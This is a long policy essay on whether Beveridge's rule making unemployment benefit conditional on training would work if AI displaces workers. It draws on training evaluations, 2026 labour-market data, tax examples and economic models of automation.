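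Sweden's experience in the 1990s shows how hard it is to separate the effects of a slump from those of the government's response. According to the review by Calmfors and colleagues, studies of Swedish training in the early 1980s generally found that it helped participants, while studies of courses in the 1990s found no clear effect or a negative one. Unemployment was far higher in the 1990s, but the programmes were also much bigger, and people were joining them to renew their benefit. Barbara Sianesi compared people who joined a programme with people who stayed openly unemployed for longer. Those who joined were more likely to be in work later, but they also spent more time on benefit.

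The most rigorous American test of training had less favourable results. The Workforce Investment Act paid for job-search help and training from 2000. Its "Gold Standard" evaluation enrolled more than 30,000 jobseekers in 28 local areas from late 2011 to early 2013, when national unemployment was around 8 per cent. Researchers randomly assigned them to three groups. The first could get basic services, personal help from staff and money for training, the second could get all of these except the training money, and the third could get only basic services. After 30 months, personal help had raised earnings, but the offer of training money had added little or nothing. Many people who could not get the money found training elsewhere, so the groups differed less in the training they received than in the training they were offered.

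Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) was closer to Beveridge's proposal. Americans who lost their jobs because of foreign competition could draw benefits for longer than other unemployed people, usually only if they were in training, though states could waive this requirement. A 2012 official evaluation found that four years after losing their jobs, participants were still earning less than similar unemployed people. But in 2018 the economist Benjamin Hyman estimated that TAA raised workers' earnings by about $50,000 over ten years, although the yearly gain had faded by the end. He compared workers whose applications were assigned, largely by chance, to federal investigators who approved them more or less readily.

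Hyman's method better accounts for the possibility that people who enter a programme already have poorer prospects. But his estimate measures the combined effect of longer benefit and training, and the workers were a small group in a large economy where employers elsewhere were still hiring. The evidence is encouraging about the kind of condition Beveridge wanted, but only on a scale at which he saw no difficulty.

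### Retraining workers whose jobs may be automated

Two recent studies use records from WIA and its successor, the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act (WIOA), to test whether American training helps people move into jobs less exposed to automation. Jacobs and Canedy (2026), in *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?*, examined more than 23 million periods of participation, mostly between 2017 and 2023. Only about 4.5 per cent included formal training. Their index of outcomes gave equal weight to the change in earnings and to whether the new job involved less routine mental and manual work.

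By this index, 61 per cent of people with formal training ended up better off, compared with 58 per cent of those without it. Most of the improvement was in pay. More than three-quarters of the trainees earned more than before, but only 39 per cent moved to work that was less routine mentally, and 29 per cent to work that was less routine manually. Among all participants with usable records, trained or not, 27 per cent returned to the same occupation and 45 per cent to the same industry. The most common occupation after training was driving heavy trucks, which several companies are trying to automate.

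Even these modest gains may be overstated. Jacobs and Canedy could calculate the index for only about 1 per cent of the records, because it requires earnings and an occupation from both before and after the programme. This excludes people who never found another job. Trainees had also been earning about half as much as other participants, so they had more room to improve, and people often enrol after an unusually bad spell from which they would partly have recovered anyway. Jacobs and Canedy therefore do not claim that training caused the difference.

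The measure of routine work suits the computers and machinery of the period better than it suits AI. A clerk who moves to a less routine office job counts as a success, even if AI is more likely to take over the new job than the old one. The results therefore describe how an underfunded system handled earlier automation. Apprenticeships and courses designed for a particular employer did comparatively well, with 71 per cent of participants better off in each. But apprenticeships require employers, so a government cannot expand them in a slump as easily as it can add classroom places.

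In *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?*, Hyman, Lahey and colleagues (2025) measured exposure to AI itself, using ratings of how many of an occupation's tasks AI could perform. They matched the trainees in about 108,000 periods of training with similar people who had received only job-search help, in the same year and from the same broad type of occupation. In the three quarters after leaving the programme, trainees from the more exposed occupations earned about $1,470 a quarter more than their matches, in 2010 dollars. Those aiming for another AI-intensive occupation gained about $1,040 a quarter, 29 per cent less.

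In a revised version with data to 2024, Hyman, Lahey and colleagues (2025) report that the gain for exposed workers rose from about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 to $3,000 in 2022–2024. They attribute the rise mainly to trainees moving into less exposed occupations, and to a lesser extent to courses in skills that complement AI.

These gains are much larger than one would expect from the Gold Standard trial. Selection may explain some of the difference, since caseworkers decide who gets training and may pick people who are more motivated in ways the records don't show. The main sample also includes only people with earnings in every quarter observed, although adding the others hardly changed the result. "Exposed" means only that AI could do much of the work in a person's old occupation. Many of these workers were cashiers, office clerks and customer service representatives who may have lost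 their jobs for other reasons.

Timing probably explains some of the rest. The first version found that the gains came mostly from the most recent years, when employers were short of workers. It concluded that training works less well in recessions, which contradicts Card and colleagues. The Gold Standard trial, which had poor results, enrolled people while unemployment was still high. But Card and colleagues also found that programmes did particularly well when people enrolled in a downturn and left in a recovery. On either account, it helps to finish a course when employers are hiring, and people lose that advantage if the slump outlasts the course.

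### Compulsion and false claims

The American training studies provide little evidence about how a compulsory rule would work. People generally apply for WIOA training and need a caseworker's approval. A compulsory rule would also bring in people who had already decided that a course was not worth their time. TAA is somewhere in between, since its participants chose to apply but could lose their extended benefit if they did not train.

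European evidence is more useful on this point. About 65 per cent of the estimates in Card and colleagues concern people who entered programmes from unemployment insurance, and who typically had to attend to keep their benefit. Training can evidently help even when it is compulsory. But officials still chose whom to send and to which course, and could pass over people who were unlikely to benefit. An automatic rule would largely prevent them from doing so.

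Requiring claimants to attend employment services can also have an effect before they attend. In the mid-1990s, Kentucky sent letters requiring some claimants to attend employment and training services, using a lottery to choose between people with the same predicted risk of long unemployment. Dan Black, Jeffrey Smith and colleagues found that those who had to attend drew benefit for about 2.2 weeks less and earned over $1,000 more in the following year. Much of the effect came from people who left benefit soon after the letter arrived, before receiving any services. The rise in earnings suggests that many of them went back to work sooner, rather than just giving up false claims.

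The letter worked in Kentucky partly because the people who received it could find jobs. In a slump, many more recipients would be unable to find any, so a fall in claims would be weak evidence that the rule had helped them.

Attending training leaves claimants less time for undeclared work, however many vacancies there are. This check on concealed earnings is therefore the purpose of the training condition that a job shortage weakens least, but Beveridge considered it a minor one.

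## How would job loss caused by AI differ from the unemployment Beveridge had in mind?

Neither the United States nor Britain had mass unemployment in late 2026. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) puts American unemployment at 4.0 per cent in November, or 6.9 million people, down from 4.5 per cent a year earlier. *Wage growth slows to 3.5 per cent as unemployment falls again* (Young, 2026) puts the British rate at 4.6 per cent from July to September, the lowest since April 2025. Both rates are about half the 8½ per cent that Beveridge assumed.

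But hiring was weak in both countries. About 120,000 fewer Americans were in work than a year earlier. Unemployment fell by about 900,000 only because the labour force shrank by a million, although participation had changed little since January. In Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026), the economist Dean Baker said that with almost no net immigration, 47,000 new jobs a month were enough to keep unemployment from rising. British employers had 690,000 vacancies, the fewest since 2014 outside the pandemic. The fall in British unemployment is also uncertain. According to EconoTimes' *UK Unemployment Falls to 4.6% as Pay Growth Slows in July-September* (2026), people leaving the official survey sample were more likely to be unemployed than those joining it.

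### Young workers in exposed occupations

The clearest sign of possible displacement by AI is among young Americans. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used monthly payroll records for 3.5 to 5 million employees. They ranked occupations by how much of the work language models could do, and compared the most exposed two-fifths with the rest. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10 per cent in the others. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the others (89 jobs rather than 110 for every 100 in November 2022). The shortfall was 15 per cent in July 2025.

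Experienced workers had no comparable gap. Employers mainly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more, and base pay hardly changed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no widespread job loss. Employment at the firms in their sample grew by about 6 per cent over the period, and by about 4 per cent in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

Economists disagree about how much of the gap AI has caused. Fortune (2026) reports that critics blame higher interest rates, earlier overhiring by technology companies, remote work and a job market with little hiring or firing. A study by Lambert and Schindler, cited in *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026), found that remote work explained the fall in entry-level employment better than AI did. The study used job advertisements and new hires in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. But jobs people can do remotely are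 often jobs AI can do (the correlation was 0.7), so the two explanations are hard to separate.

A general hiring slowdown can also look like discrimination against the young. If firms stop recruiting, the group aged 22 to 25 shrinks first, because its members turn 26 and nobody replaces them. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) describes a similar objection from other research. Competition from older applicants may add to the effect. In May 2026, people with at least ten years' experience submitted 30 per cent of applications for American entry-level jobs, according to figures from the job site Indeed in *The Capability Transfer* (2026).

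In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, a summary of their research, Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and that it remains when they exclude technology firms or control for remote work. The losses are also concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, while employment is flat or rising where people mostly use it to assist their own work. The other explanations do not naturally predict that pattern. However, the gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller gap than the payroll records. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and do not claim to have measured AI's causal effect. AI has probably reduced some entry-level hiring, but the size of the reduction is not yet known.

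### A slump or a lasting substitution

Beveridge expected the state to prevent mass unemployment largely by keeping up total spending. In a slump, firms lay people off because they cannot sell what those people make, so they have reason to hire again when customers return. A firm that has replaced its clerks with AI may handle extra orders by using more AI instead of rehiring clerks.

Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, describe the difference with a standard formula from economics. They combine human cognitive work, H, and AI into a total cognitive input, S:

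S = (βH^ω + (1 − β)AI^ω)^(1/ω).

The weight β sets the initial importance of human work, and ω measures how easily AI can replace it. AI is a tool that needs people to use it when ω is below zero, and it can do the work alone when ω is between zero and one.

Suppose β is one half and the amount of AI grows from 1 to 16 while the amount of human work stays at 1. People initially receive half the income from cognitive work. If ω is −1, their share rises to 94 per cent, because human work has become the scarce input. If ω is ½, it falls to 20 per cent. Extra spending would create many jobs for people in the first case and far fewer in the second. An economy could also fall between these cases, with AI able to take over some essential tasks but not others.

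If AI permanently replaced workers, Beveridge's concession would matter more, because people would stay unemployed for longer and more of them would come under the training condition, even if total unemployment did not change. His plan allowed the Minister to lengthen the unconditional period in a depression, but postponing the condition only makes sense if the depression will end. If demand for a kind of work has gone for good, the Minister would have to keep extending the period or eventually apply the condition to everyone who was waiting.

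Job loss caused by AI would differ from the unemployment of the 1930s in degree rather than in kind, since the distressed coalfields had also lost some jobs permanently. In 1928 the Industrial Transference Board could still hope to move surplus miners to growing towns and industries. If AI affected many occupations at the same time, displaced workers would have fewer places to go.

### Harm that claimant counts miss

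A fall in demand for labour can lead to unemployment or to lower pay. Suppose a worker is paid £20 an hour for work that AI can do for £8. If the minimum wage is £12, employers will use AI and the worker will claim benefit. If there is no minimum wage, the worker may keep the job at £8 and not be counted as unemployed. Growiec and colleagues therefore leave open whether advanced AI would raise unemployment, because that depends partly on what wages people will accept. They are more confident that workers would become poorer relative to the owners of capital and AI.

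Lower wages would make the offer-of-work test easier to apply, because there would still be jobs to offer. But Beveridge required claimants to accept work at the standard wage. If that wage had fallen below what a household needed, a claimant could pass the test by taking a job and still be unable to live on the pay. Beveridge's unemployment benefit would not protect them, because they would no longer be unemployed.

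So far, AI seems to keep people out of jobs more often than it lowers their pay. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) reports a simulation in which AI systems compete with people for jobs at 70 per cent of the human wage. In a market that began with 250 positions, AI reduced human employment by 12.2 workers. Even when dismissals were prohibitively expensive, human employment still fell by 5.0 workers, because AI took openings that people would otherwise have filled. The numbers depend on the chosen wage and other assumptions, but the simulation shows how a ban on layoffs could protect existing workers and leave new ones without work.

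Unemployment statistics include a graduate who is looking for a first job, but not one who has stopped looking. In November 2026, 5.5 million Americans outside the labour force wanted a job, compared with 6.9 million who were officially unemployed. Helen Gray of the Learning and Work Institute, a British research organisation, says in Vigar (2026), *Labour Market Briefing*, that about a million young people in Britain are not in work, education or training. Three in four of them get little support, because the government aims help at people on unemployment-related benefits. Gray points to falling employment in shops and hospitality, which lost 140,000 jobs in a year, and does not blame AI.

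If AI mostly keeps people from getting jobs, Beveridge's concession matters less, because fewer claimants would reach six months on benefit and the training centres might cope. But the training condition would also miss many people who needed training. Ideally, Beveridge wanted boys and girls to be in training from their first day without work. That rule suits people who can't get into work better than his rule for adults does, but it would apply to an unemployed 22-year-old graduate only if the government extended both the rule and the benefit.

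### Training for a job that may not last

The kind of training Beveridge wanted brings benefits over several years, so it works best when the new occupation lasts. If AI takes over a fifth of the remaining jobs in that occupation each year, almost half will be gone within three years. Someone who starts a one-year course at the beginning of that period will face a much smaller job market by the second year after it ends, when the evaluations collected by Card and colleagues found most of the gain from training. If AI takes over a twentieth of the remaining jobs each year, 86 per cent will be left after three years, and the course is much more likely to be worth the effort.

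A centre is also limited in the kind of knowledge it can teach. Brynjolfsson and colleagues distinguish codified knowledge, which people can learn from textbooks and written procedures, from tacit knowledge, which they acquire through practice and from colleagues. Employment has fallen for young people in occupations that rely on codified knowledge and risen for experienced workers in occupations that rely on tacit knowledge. Classrooms mainly provide codified knowledge, and people usually need an employer willing to take on a beginner to acquire tacit knowledge.

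Growiec and colleagues suggest that a shortage of robots could temporarily favour manual workers, such as those the interwar centres trained, over office workers. But if many former office workers entered manual trades, they would compete with one another and with existing workers.

The comparison supports a harsher conclusion than Beveridge's, which applied only to large numbers of people. If officials cannot tell which occupations will last, compulsory training could waste people's time whether it involves 10,000 of them or a million. Sydney Silverman objected in 1946 that a breakdown would leave no suitable trade to train people for, and his objection is closer to this problem than anything Beveridge wrote about numbers. A government could still allow for some of the uncertainty by offering shorter courses and letting people return for more.

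### Who would have a benefit to lose?

Conditions on benefit can only influence people who receive it. American unemployment insurance generally requires about 12 months of sufficient earnings, which excludes most new graduates, according to Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era*. About 1.2 million Americans completed a bachelor's degree in 2024. Self-employed people are also usually excluded, because employers' payroll taxes fund the system. They numbered about 16.5 million in 2025, roughly a tenth of the labour force, according to Equitable Growth's *What happens to U.S. workers without access to Unemployment Insurance*.

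In 2022 official statisticians found that almost three-quarters of unemployed people who might have qualified for benefit had not applied. Those who do claim can draw benefit for up to 26 weeks in most states, but for only 12 in Florida, Kentucky and North Carolina. Most of the 1.9 million Americans who had been out of work for at least 27 weeks in November 2026 had therefore probably exhausted any ordinary benefit. If benefit had been conditional on training after six months, there would have been almost no benefit left to withhold from them.

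Few people are subject to a condition, which weakens the concession, but the number is small only because so many people have no insurance. When Congress temporarily covered many of them during the pandemic, the share of unemployed people receiving benefit rose to as much as 88 per cent. If a government did the same for people displaced by AI, any condition it attached would apply to many more of them.

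Beveridge also excluded self-employed people from unemployment benefit, though he proposed a separate training benefit for those who lost their livelihood. This was partly because their unemployment is hard to define. A freelance translator may lose two-thirds of her commissions to AI and still work every week. Since she is still working, an official cannot offer her a job to test whether she is involuntarily idle.

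Salaried employees are easier to insure, but a subsistence benefit would replace only a small part of their former income. Few people used to a professional salary would settle down on it, so Beveridge's main reason for the training condition would apply less strongly to them. They might still hold out for work at their old level. The unemployment rate among American graduates aged 25 and over fell from 2.9 per cent in November 2025 to 2.4 per cent in November 2026, so there was no sign yet that large numbers of them had lost their jobs.

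### A richer country with a poorer insurance fund

Beveridge's fifth reason for Assumption C was that unemployment raises the cost of benefits while shrinking the national income that pays for them. A slump does both, because idle people produce nothing. When AI replaces a worker, the work still gets done, and output may rise.

An example economy has 100 workers, each paid 6, and a total output of 1,000. The state takes a third of wages in tax and insurance contributions, and 15 per cent of profits. The rate on wages is about the OECD average, according to *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026). The other numbers are illustrative. In both the slump and the AI case below, ten workers lose their jobs and receive a benefit of 3 each.

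| | At the start | Slump | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 1,000 | 900 | 1,100 |
| Wages | 600 | 540 | 540 |
| Profits | 400 | 360 | 560 |
| Tax and contributions from wages | 200 | 180 | 180 |
| Tax from profits | 60 | 54 | 84 |
| Benefits for the ten unemployed | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Left for other spending | 260 | 204 | 234 |

In both the slump and the AI case, an insurance fund that depended on wages would lose a tenth of its contributions and gain ten claimants. In the AI case, the state as a whole would also have 26 less for other spending than at the start, even though output had grown by a tenth. It could make up the difference by raising the tax on profits from 15 to about 20 per cent. In the slump, it would have to make up a shortfall of 56 from an economy that had shrunk.

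Beveridge proposed flat contributions, so lower wages alone would not reduce revenue. But revenue would fall if fewer people worked, and contributions would take a larger share of workers' wages as those wages fell.

In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood argue that advanced AI could erode the two main sources of modern tax revenue, labour income and human consumption, in two stages. In the first, AI displaces workers, and consumption taxes could become the main source of revenue. These taxes fall on profits when the owners spend them. In the example, if people spent all their income within the country, a tax of about 3 per cent on spending would raise the missing 26, though unemployed people would pay it too. In the second stage, AI systems would produce most economic value and use a growing share of resources. Taxing human consumption might then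 raise too little, so the state would have to tax the AI systems directly.

The example also assumes that the new profits stay in the country. Wossnig contrasts the United States, home to the owners of the leading AI companies, with Britain, which would pay licence fees for their technology. In his model these fees are about an eighth of output, and he thinks they could reach a quarter. If all 160 of the extra profits in the AI column went abroad untaxed, the state would have 210 left after paying benefits, hardly more than in the slump. Output would still rise to 1,100, but only 940 of it would belong to residents, so national income would shrink, as Beveridge feared.

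The affordability argument is therefore weaker for a country that owns the AI or can tax it, but nearly as strong as Beveridge made it for other countries. Wossnig finds that ordinary corporate taxes and taxes on robots or computing leave most of the foreign owner's income untaxed. A tax on revenue earned in the country, or on licence fees paid abroad, would cover more of that income. Neither tax would restore the link between work and contributions that Beveridge's insurance depended on.

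### Cheaper teaching and cheaper checks

AI could also relax the limit that Beveridge had in mind. Software can teach many people at once and at any hour, and a government could expand it faster than it could train instructors. The evidence from education is mixed. Three randomised trials reported in 2026 tested AI tutors:

| Place | What the researchers tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone | Eight weeks of teacher-led use of Google's Gemini tutor | Mathematics scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations |
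| Tennessee | Khan Academy lessons with an AI tutor in 18 middle schools | Small gains, similar to those from the lessons without the tutor |
| A US university | Access to an AI tutor in courses taught by 30 instructors | Final grades fell by 0.37 standard deviations compared with other sections of the same course |

In *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone*, Google DeepMind reported a gain of 0.26 standard deviations, which would move an average pupil from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile. Google DeepMind put this at more than a year of typical progress. The stronger pupils gained most. The university result in Liu and colleagues' *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* would move an average student down to about the 36th percentile.

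None of these trials involved unemployed adults learning a trade, so they are only a rough guide. Oreopoulos and Low found in *One Click Away* that pupils in Tennessee seldom used the tutor. A training condition could make people log in without making them try to learn. The Sierra Leone programme relied on teachers to lead the sessions, so a government that copied it would still need staff. If stronger learners gain most from AI teaching, it may do least for the people who have the most trouble finding work.

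Suppose AI nevertheless tripled the capacity of the training system in the earlier example, from 100,000 people a year to 300,000. By Levy Yeyati's formula, about 270,000 people from a queue of 550,000 would then complete training each year, and the average time to complete would fall from five and a half years to two. But if employers had only 100,000 suitable vacancies a year, the other 170,000 people would remain unemployed after training, or take jobs that someone else would have filled.

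Cheap instruction does not give employers more work that needs people. It may help where a firm cannot find someone with a particular skill. But an AI system that can teach bookkeeping well can probably also keep the books, so the subjects that become cheapest to teach may be those that lead to the fewest jobs.

Automated casework would ease the shortage of officials, because software could read claims, suggest vacancies and check every claimant's job search each fortnight. But more frequent checks also produce more mistakes. If each fortnightly check wrongly fails 1 per cent of willing claimants, and the errors are independent, about 23 per cent of those claimants will fail at least once in a year. Someone who does not want a job could also use AI to send out hundreds of plausible applications with almost no effort, which would make the number of applications nearly useless as evidence of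 willingness to work.

Officials in Michigan relied too heavily on such a system. From 2013 the state's unemployment agency used software called MiDAS to identify fraud, sometimes without human review. The state later reviewed about 22,000 decisions made without human review and found that about 93 per cent were wrong. MiDAS was much cruder than current AI, and a better system with human appeals could avoid many of its errors.

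AI therefore weakens the part of Beveridge's concession that depends on instructors and officials, but it does not remove the shortage of jobs and may worsen it.

### The case for ordinary reallocation

These differences may matter little if AI displaces workers slowly. An economy can absorb a large change over decades as people retire, change jobs and enter new occupations. Researchers at Yale University's Budget Lab, writing for Brookings, found that the mix of occupations stayed broadly stable in the 33 months after ChatGPT appeared. A later Yale analysis found no connection between the use of AI and changes in employment or unemployment. According to Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds*, the occupational mix was changing in much the same way as it had when computers and the internet spread.

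Adoption takes time because firms have to reorganise their work and make other investments before they gain much from a new technology. Growiec and colleagues accept that this has probably limited AI's economic effects so far. In a survey of managers reported in *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026), the most common answer was that AI would have no effect on the firm's entry-level hiring, while 31.3 per cent of firms expected a reduction and 5.5 per cent expected an increase. Among large firms in the information economy, however, 43 per cent expected a reduction.

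Recent American unemployment also doesn't look like the result of mass dismissals. In November 2026, 1.9 million people had been unemployed for less than five weeks, about 623,000 fewer than a year earlier. If AI were rapidly putting experienced people out of work, this number should have risen.

If displacement stays gradual, most people will find work within six months, and the number subject to a training condition will remain manageable. Beveridge's concession would then matter no more than in any other period of low unemployment. Time also helps on Levy Yeyati's slow path, where far fewer displaced workers give up than when the same amount of automation happens quickly.

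Reallocation can leave lasting damage even when most displaced workers find new jobs. In the simulation in *Displacement Is Endogenous*, 94 per cent of dismissed workers eventually found work again, but unemployment rose by 4.1 percentage points. Some later lost their new jobs, and AI took openings that other people would have filled. This result is a warning that a high re-employment rate can hide rising unemployment. It is not a forecast, because the simulation assumed that AI could compete for every opening.

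The stable occupational mix is also reassuring about the whole workforce, but less so about small groups, because workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations could fall well behind without changing the national totals much. Figures to mid-2026 also reflect only the AI systems firms had already adopted. They support the gradual case for that period, but they cannot show how quickly firms will replace workers with more capable systems.

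## Can employment be maintained if AI can do much of the work?

Beveridge thought the only answer to mass unemployment was to prevent it. He gave an early account of how to do so in a 1943 BBC talk, *Can Unemployment Be Prevented?*, while still working on *Full Employment in a Free Society* (1944). He explained that full employment meant always having more vacant jobs than unemployed men, so that anyone who lost a job could find another without delay. According to *The Beveridge Plan*, an extract from a 1983 study by Helen Ginsburg posted by the American full-employment campaign NJFAC, the book added that the jobs should pay fair wages and be in places where unemployed people could be expected to take them.

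Beveridge wanted vacancies to outnumber the unemployed because a shortage of workers does less harm than a shortage of jobs. An employer who can't fill a post loses some profit, but a worker who can't find a job learns that he is "of no use". Beveridge called this a personal catastrophe, even if insurance gave the worker enough to live on. Britain was well short of his standard in late 2026, when it had more than twice as many unemployed people as vacancies.

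In *Full Employment in a Free Society*, Beveridge set a target of no more than 3 per cent unemployment, down from the 8½ per cent he had budgeted for two years earlier. Three per cent of the 18.4 million employees in his plan would be about 550,000 people, most of them between jobs for a few weeks. The training condition would have applied to very few of them, and officials would nearly always have had a vacancy to offer the rest as a test of their willingness to work.

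Following the economist John Maynard Keynes, Beveridge argued that employment depends on total spending by consumers, businesses and governments. If private spending fell short, the state should spend enough to make up the difference. He also wanted the state to influence where industry was located and to help workers move between jobs. As evidence that the state could maintain employment, he pointed out that Britain had abolished mass unemployment in both world wars.

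Beveridge ruled out "digging holes and filling them" because he wanted people to produce things that others needed. He also ruled out reducing the supply of labour, through shorter hours or earlier retirement, as a way to maintain employment. He favoured some of these changes for other reasons, but thought that people who produced less would be less able to give employment to others.

### How far the White Paper followed him

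The coalition government published its own White Paper on employment policy in May 1944, before Beveridge's book came out. In it, the government accepted responsibility for "a high and stable level of employment", and Ernest Bevin, the Minister of Labour, told the Commons that the country was finally abandoning past doctrines (Hansard (1944)). The government also accepted that employment depended on total spending. Local authorities would submit five-year programmes of public works, which the government could speed up when private investment fell.

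Beveridge suggested in 1942 that insurance contributions might fall in bad times, and the 1944 White Paper turned this into a tentative schedule. According to *The British White Paper on Employment Policy*, a summary that American officials wrote that year, a man's standard weekly contribution of 4s. 3d. might rise to 5s. 6d. when unemployment was below 5 per cent and fall to 3s. when it was above 11 per cent. But the schedule assumed average unemployment of 8 per cent, and the government still intended to balance its budget over a longer period.

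In a speech at Sheffield, Beveridge welcomed the break with the economic policies of 1931 but complained that the government aimed to stabilise employment rather than achieve full employment. He also doubted that it could postpone work on roads, schools and hospitals to suit private business. In *Sir William Beveridge on Employment* (1944), The Spectator judged the first criticism damaging and the second too sweeping, since careful planning could allow some of this work to be postponed.

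The economist John Jewkes, who had helped prepare the White Paper, thought Beveridge's 3 per cent impossibly low, but he was wrong. In *The Implications of Full Employment* (1955), the UK government reported that most parts of the country had had full employment for almost all of the previous ten years, and unemployment stayed below 3 per cent for most of the following decade. It is less clear that the policy caused this. The economist R. C. O. Matthews argued in 1968 that the main cause was strong private investment, since the government had generally not been adding to demand by running large deficits.

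Another of Jewkes's doubts matters more for AI. In *Second Thoughts on the British White Paper on Employment Policy* (1946), he argued that spending was the obvious remedy for a temporary fall in trade but had "only a limited part to play" after a permanent change in demand or technique. In that case it might cause inflation, because the money would go to industries that were already busy. He also doubted that officials could tell the two kinds of change apart in time, and asked whether anyone in 1924 could have foreseen the long decline of the cotton industry.

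### Spending when employers want fewer people

Beveridge assumed in his 1943 talk that if nobody wants what a man has been doing, "there is something for which he is wanted". He supported this by saying that the needs of peace were unlimited. They may well be, but with AI, meeting a need might no longer require employing a person.

Suppose a government wants to restore a million jobs that each cost an employer £30,000 a year. If 60p of every extra pound spent goes to wages, spending has to rise by £50 billion a year. If firms use so much AI that only 20p goes to wages, it has to rise by £150 billion. If AI can do all the extra work for less than the lowest wage that people will accept or the law allows, no amount of general spending will restore the jobs.

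Inflation might be less of an obstacle than Jewkes feared, because firms with cheap AI could expand output quickly until they ran short of chips, electricity or materials. The government could also choose what to buy. Spending on nursing, childcare or teaching would employ more people than spending on software, at least while the public preferred people to do the work. Demand management would then become a policy of paying for particular kinds of human work.

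Beveridge's objection to shorter hours, that they would lower production, would be weaker if AI did much of the producing, because people could then work less without making the country poorer. If there were a fifth less work for people to do, cutting the working week from 40 hours to 32 could in principle share the remaining work among everyone. But weekly pay would also fall by a fifth unless hourly pay rose by a quarter, and higher labour costs would give employers another reason to use AI. Work is also hard to share when the remaining jobs need skills that most displaced workers lack.

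### Slowing automation

A government could instead try to keep automation from displacing workers faster than they can change jobs. The economists Martin Beraja and Nathan Zorzi argue for this without assuming that automation is bad in the long run. In their model, displaced workers take time to move to other work and can't borrow much against their future earnings, so they have to cut their spending immediately rather than spread the loss over many years. Firms decide whether to automate based on their own cost savings and ignore that workers' losses come when they are hardest to bear.

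Beraja and Zorzi (2022), in *Inefficient Automation*, therefore find that a government should slow automation down even if it does not want to redistribute income. They estimate that doing so would raise welfare by 4 per cent, and find that it remains worthwhile when social insurance is generous. Nils Lehr and Pascual Restrepo reach a similar conclusion in *Optimal Gradualism*, which calculates temporary taxes on new technology and on trade. These taxes would be highest at first, when people have had the least time to adjust, and would then gradually fall to zero.

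Both arguments depend on there being other jobs for the workers to move into. If other occupations are growing, a delay lets people reach them with less hardship, as on Levy Yeyati's slower adoption path. If AI will take over most occupations, a delay mainly lets older workers reach retirement. If careers last 40 years, about 2.5 per cent of the workforce retires each year, so employers could reduce human work at that rate without dismissing anybody. But they would have to stop hiring young people, who already seem to be bearing most of the loss of employment in exposed occupations.

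Delaying automation also postpones any lower prices or improvements AI would have brought. If only one country taxed automation, firms might move the automated work abroad.

### Why firms might automate too much

A model published in March 2026 gives a different reason for restraint, which is that firms may destroy the demand for their own products. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, consider an industry of N identical firms. Each chooses what share of its jobs, α, to hand to AI. Automating a job saves s, the difference between the wage and the cost of AI, but it also reduces spending on the industry's products by

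ℓ = λ(1 − η)w.

Here w is the wage, η is the share of it that a displaced worker recovers through a new job or benefits, and λ is the share of income that workers spend on the industry's products. The lost sales fall on all the firms equally, so the firm that automates bears only ℓ/N. Fitting AI into a business gets harder with each job automated, at a rate k. A firm that considers only its own profit automates up to α = (s − ℓ/N)/k. If all the firms could agree to maximise their joint profit, they would stop at α = (s − ℓ)/k.

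One of the paper's numerical examples has seven firms. The wage is 100 and AI costs 30, so automating a job saves 70. A displaced worker recovers 30 of the lost wage, for a net loss of 70. Because workers spend half their income on the industry's products, the industry loses 35 in sales, but the firm that automated the job loses only 5 of that. With k at 100, the formulas give the following results.

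| | Jobs automated | Profit per original job, compared with no automation | Workers' income per original job |
|---|---|---|---|
| No automation | 0% | 0 | 100 |
| All firms agree | 35% | +6.1 | 75.5 |
| Each firm decides alone | 65% | +1.6 | 54.5 |

Both owners and workers would be better off if the firms held back. But a single firm that returned to 35 per cent while the others stayed at 65 would lose 4.5 per original job, since it would give up savings and still suffer from its rivals' layoffs. So firms don't hold back even when they know that everyone will end up worse off. A monopoly would stop at 35 per cent because it would bear the whole loss of sales.

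A basic income, an unconditional regular payment to everyone, does not change this calculation. People would spend some of the money on the industry's products, and each firm would receive its share whether or not it automated. Automating one more job would still save 70 and cost the firm 5 in sales, so firms would still automate 65 per cent of jobs. A tax on profits has no effect either, because the choice that gives the highest profit before tax also gives the highest profit after it.

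Payments made only to displaced workers have a different effect because they raise η. If workers recovered 60 per cent of their old wage instead of 30, the industry would lose only 20 in sales for each automated job, and the automation rate that is best for firms jointly would rise from 35 to 50 per cent. Firms deciding alone would automate 67 per cent, slightly more than before. Unemployment benefit would thus make each layoff less damaging, but it wouldn't save any jobs.

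Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that only a tax on automation itself fully corrects the problem. In the example, a tax of 30 per automated job, equal to the sales other firms lose, brings the automation rate down to 35 per cent. But this does not secure full employment. If AI became free, firms deciding alone would automate 95 per cent of jobs, and the same tax would reduce that only to 65 per cent. The tax removes automation that lowers total profits, and there is less of that kind as AI gets cheaper. The government would also have to find out which jobs each firm had automated, which is hard when a firm never creates a post.

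The finding about basic income is only that the payment gives a firm no reason to keep a worker it could replace. Beveridge's case for spending was that firms would hire workers to meet the demand. The main version of the model excludes this effect because each firm produces a fixed amount, so extra spending raises prices and can't lead firms to hire. It therefore can't show whether a basic income would support employment in this way.

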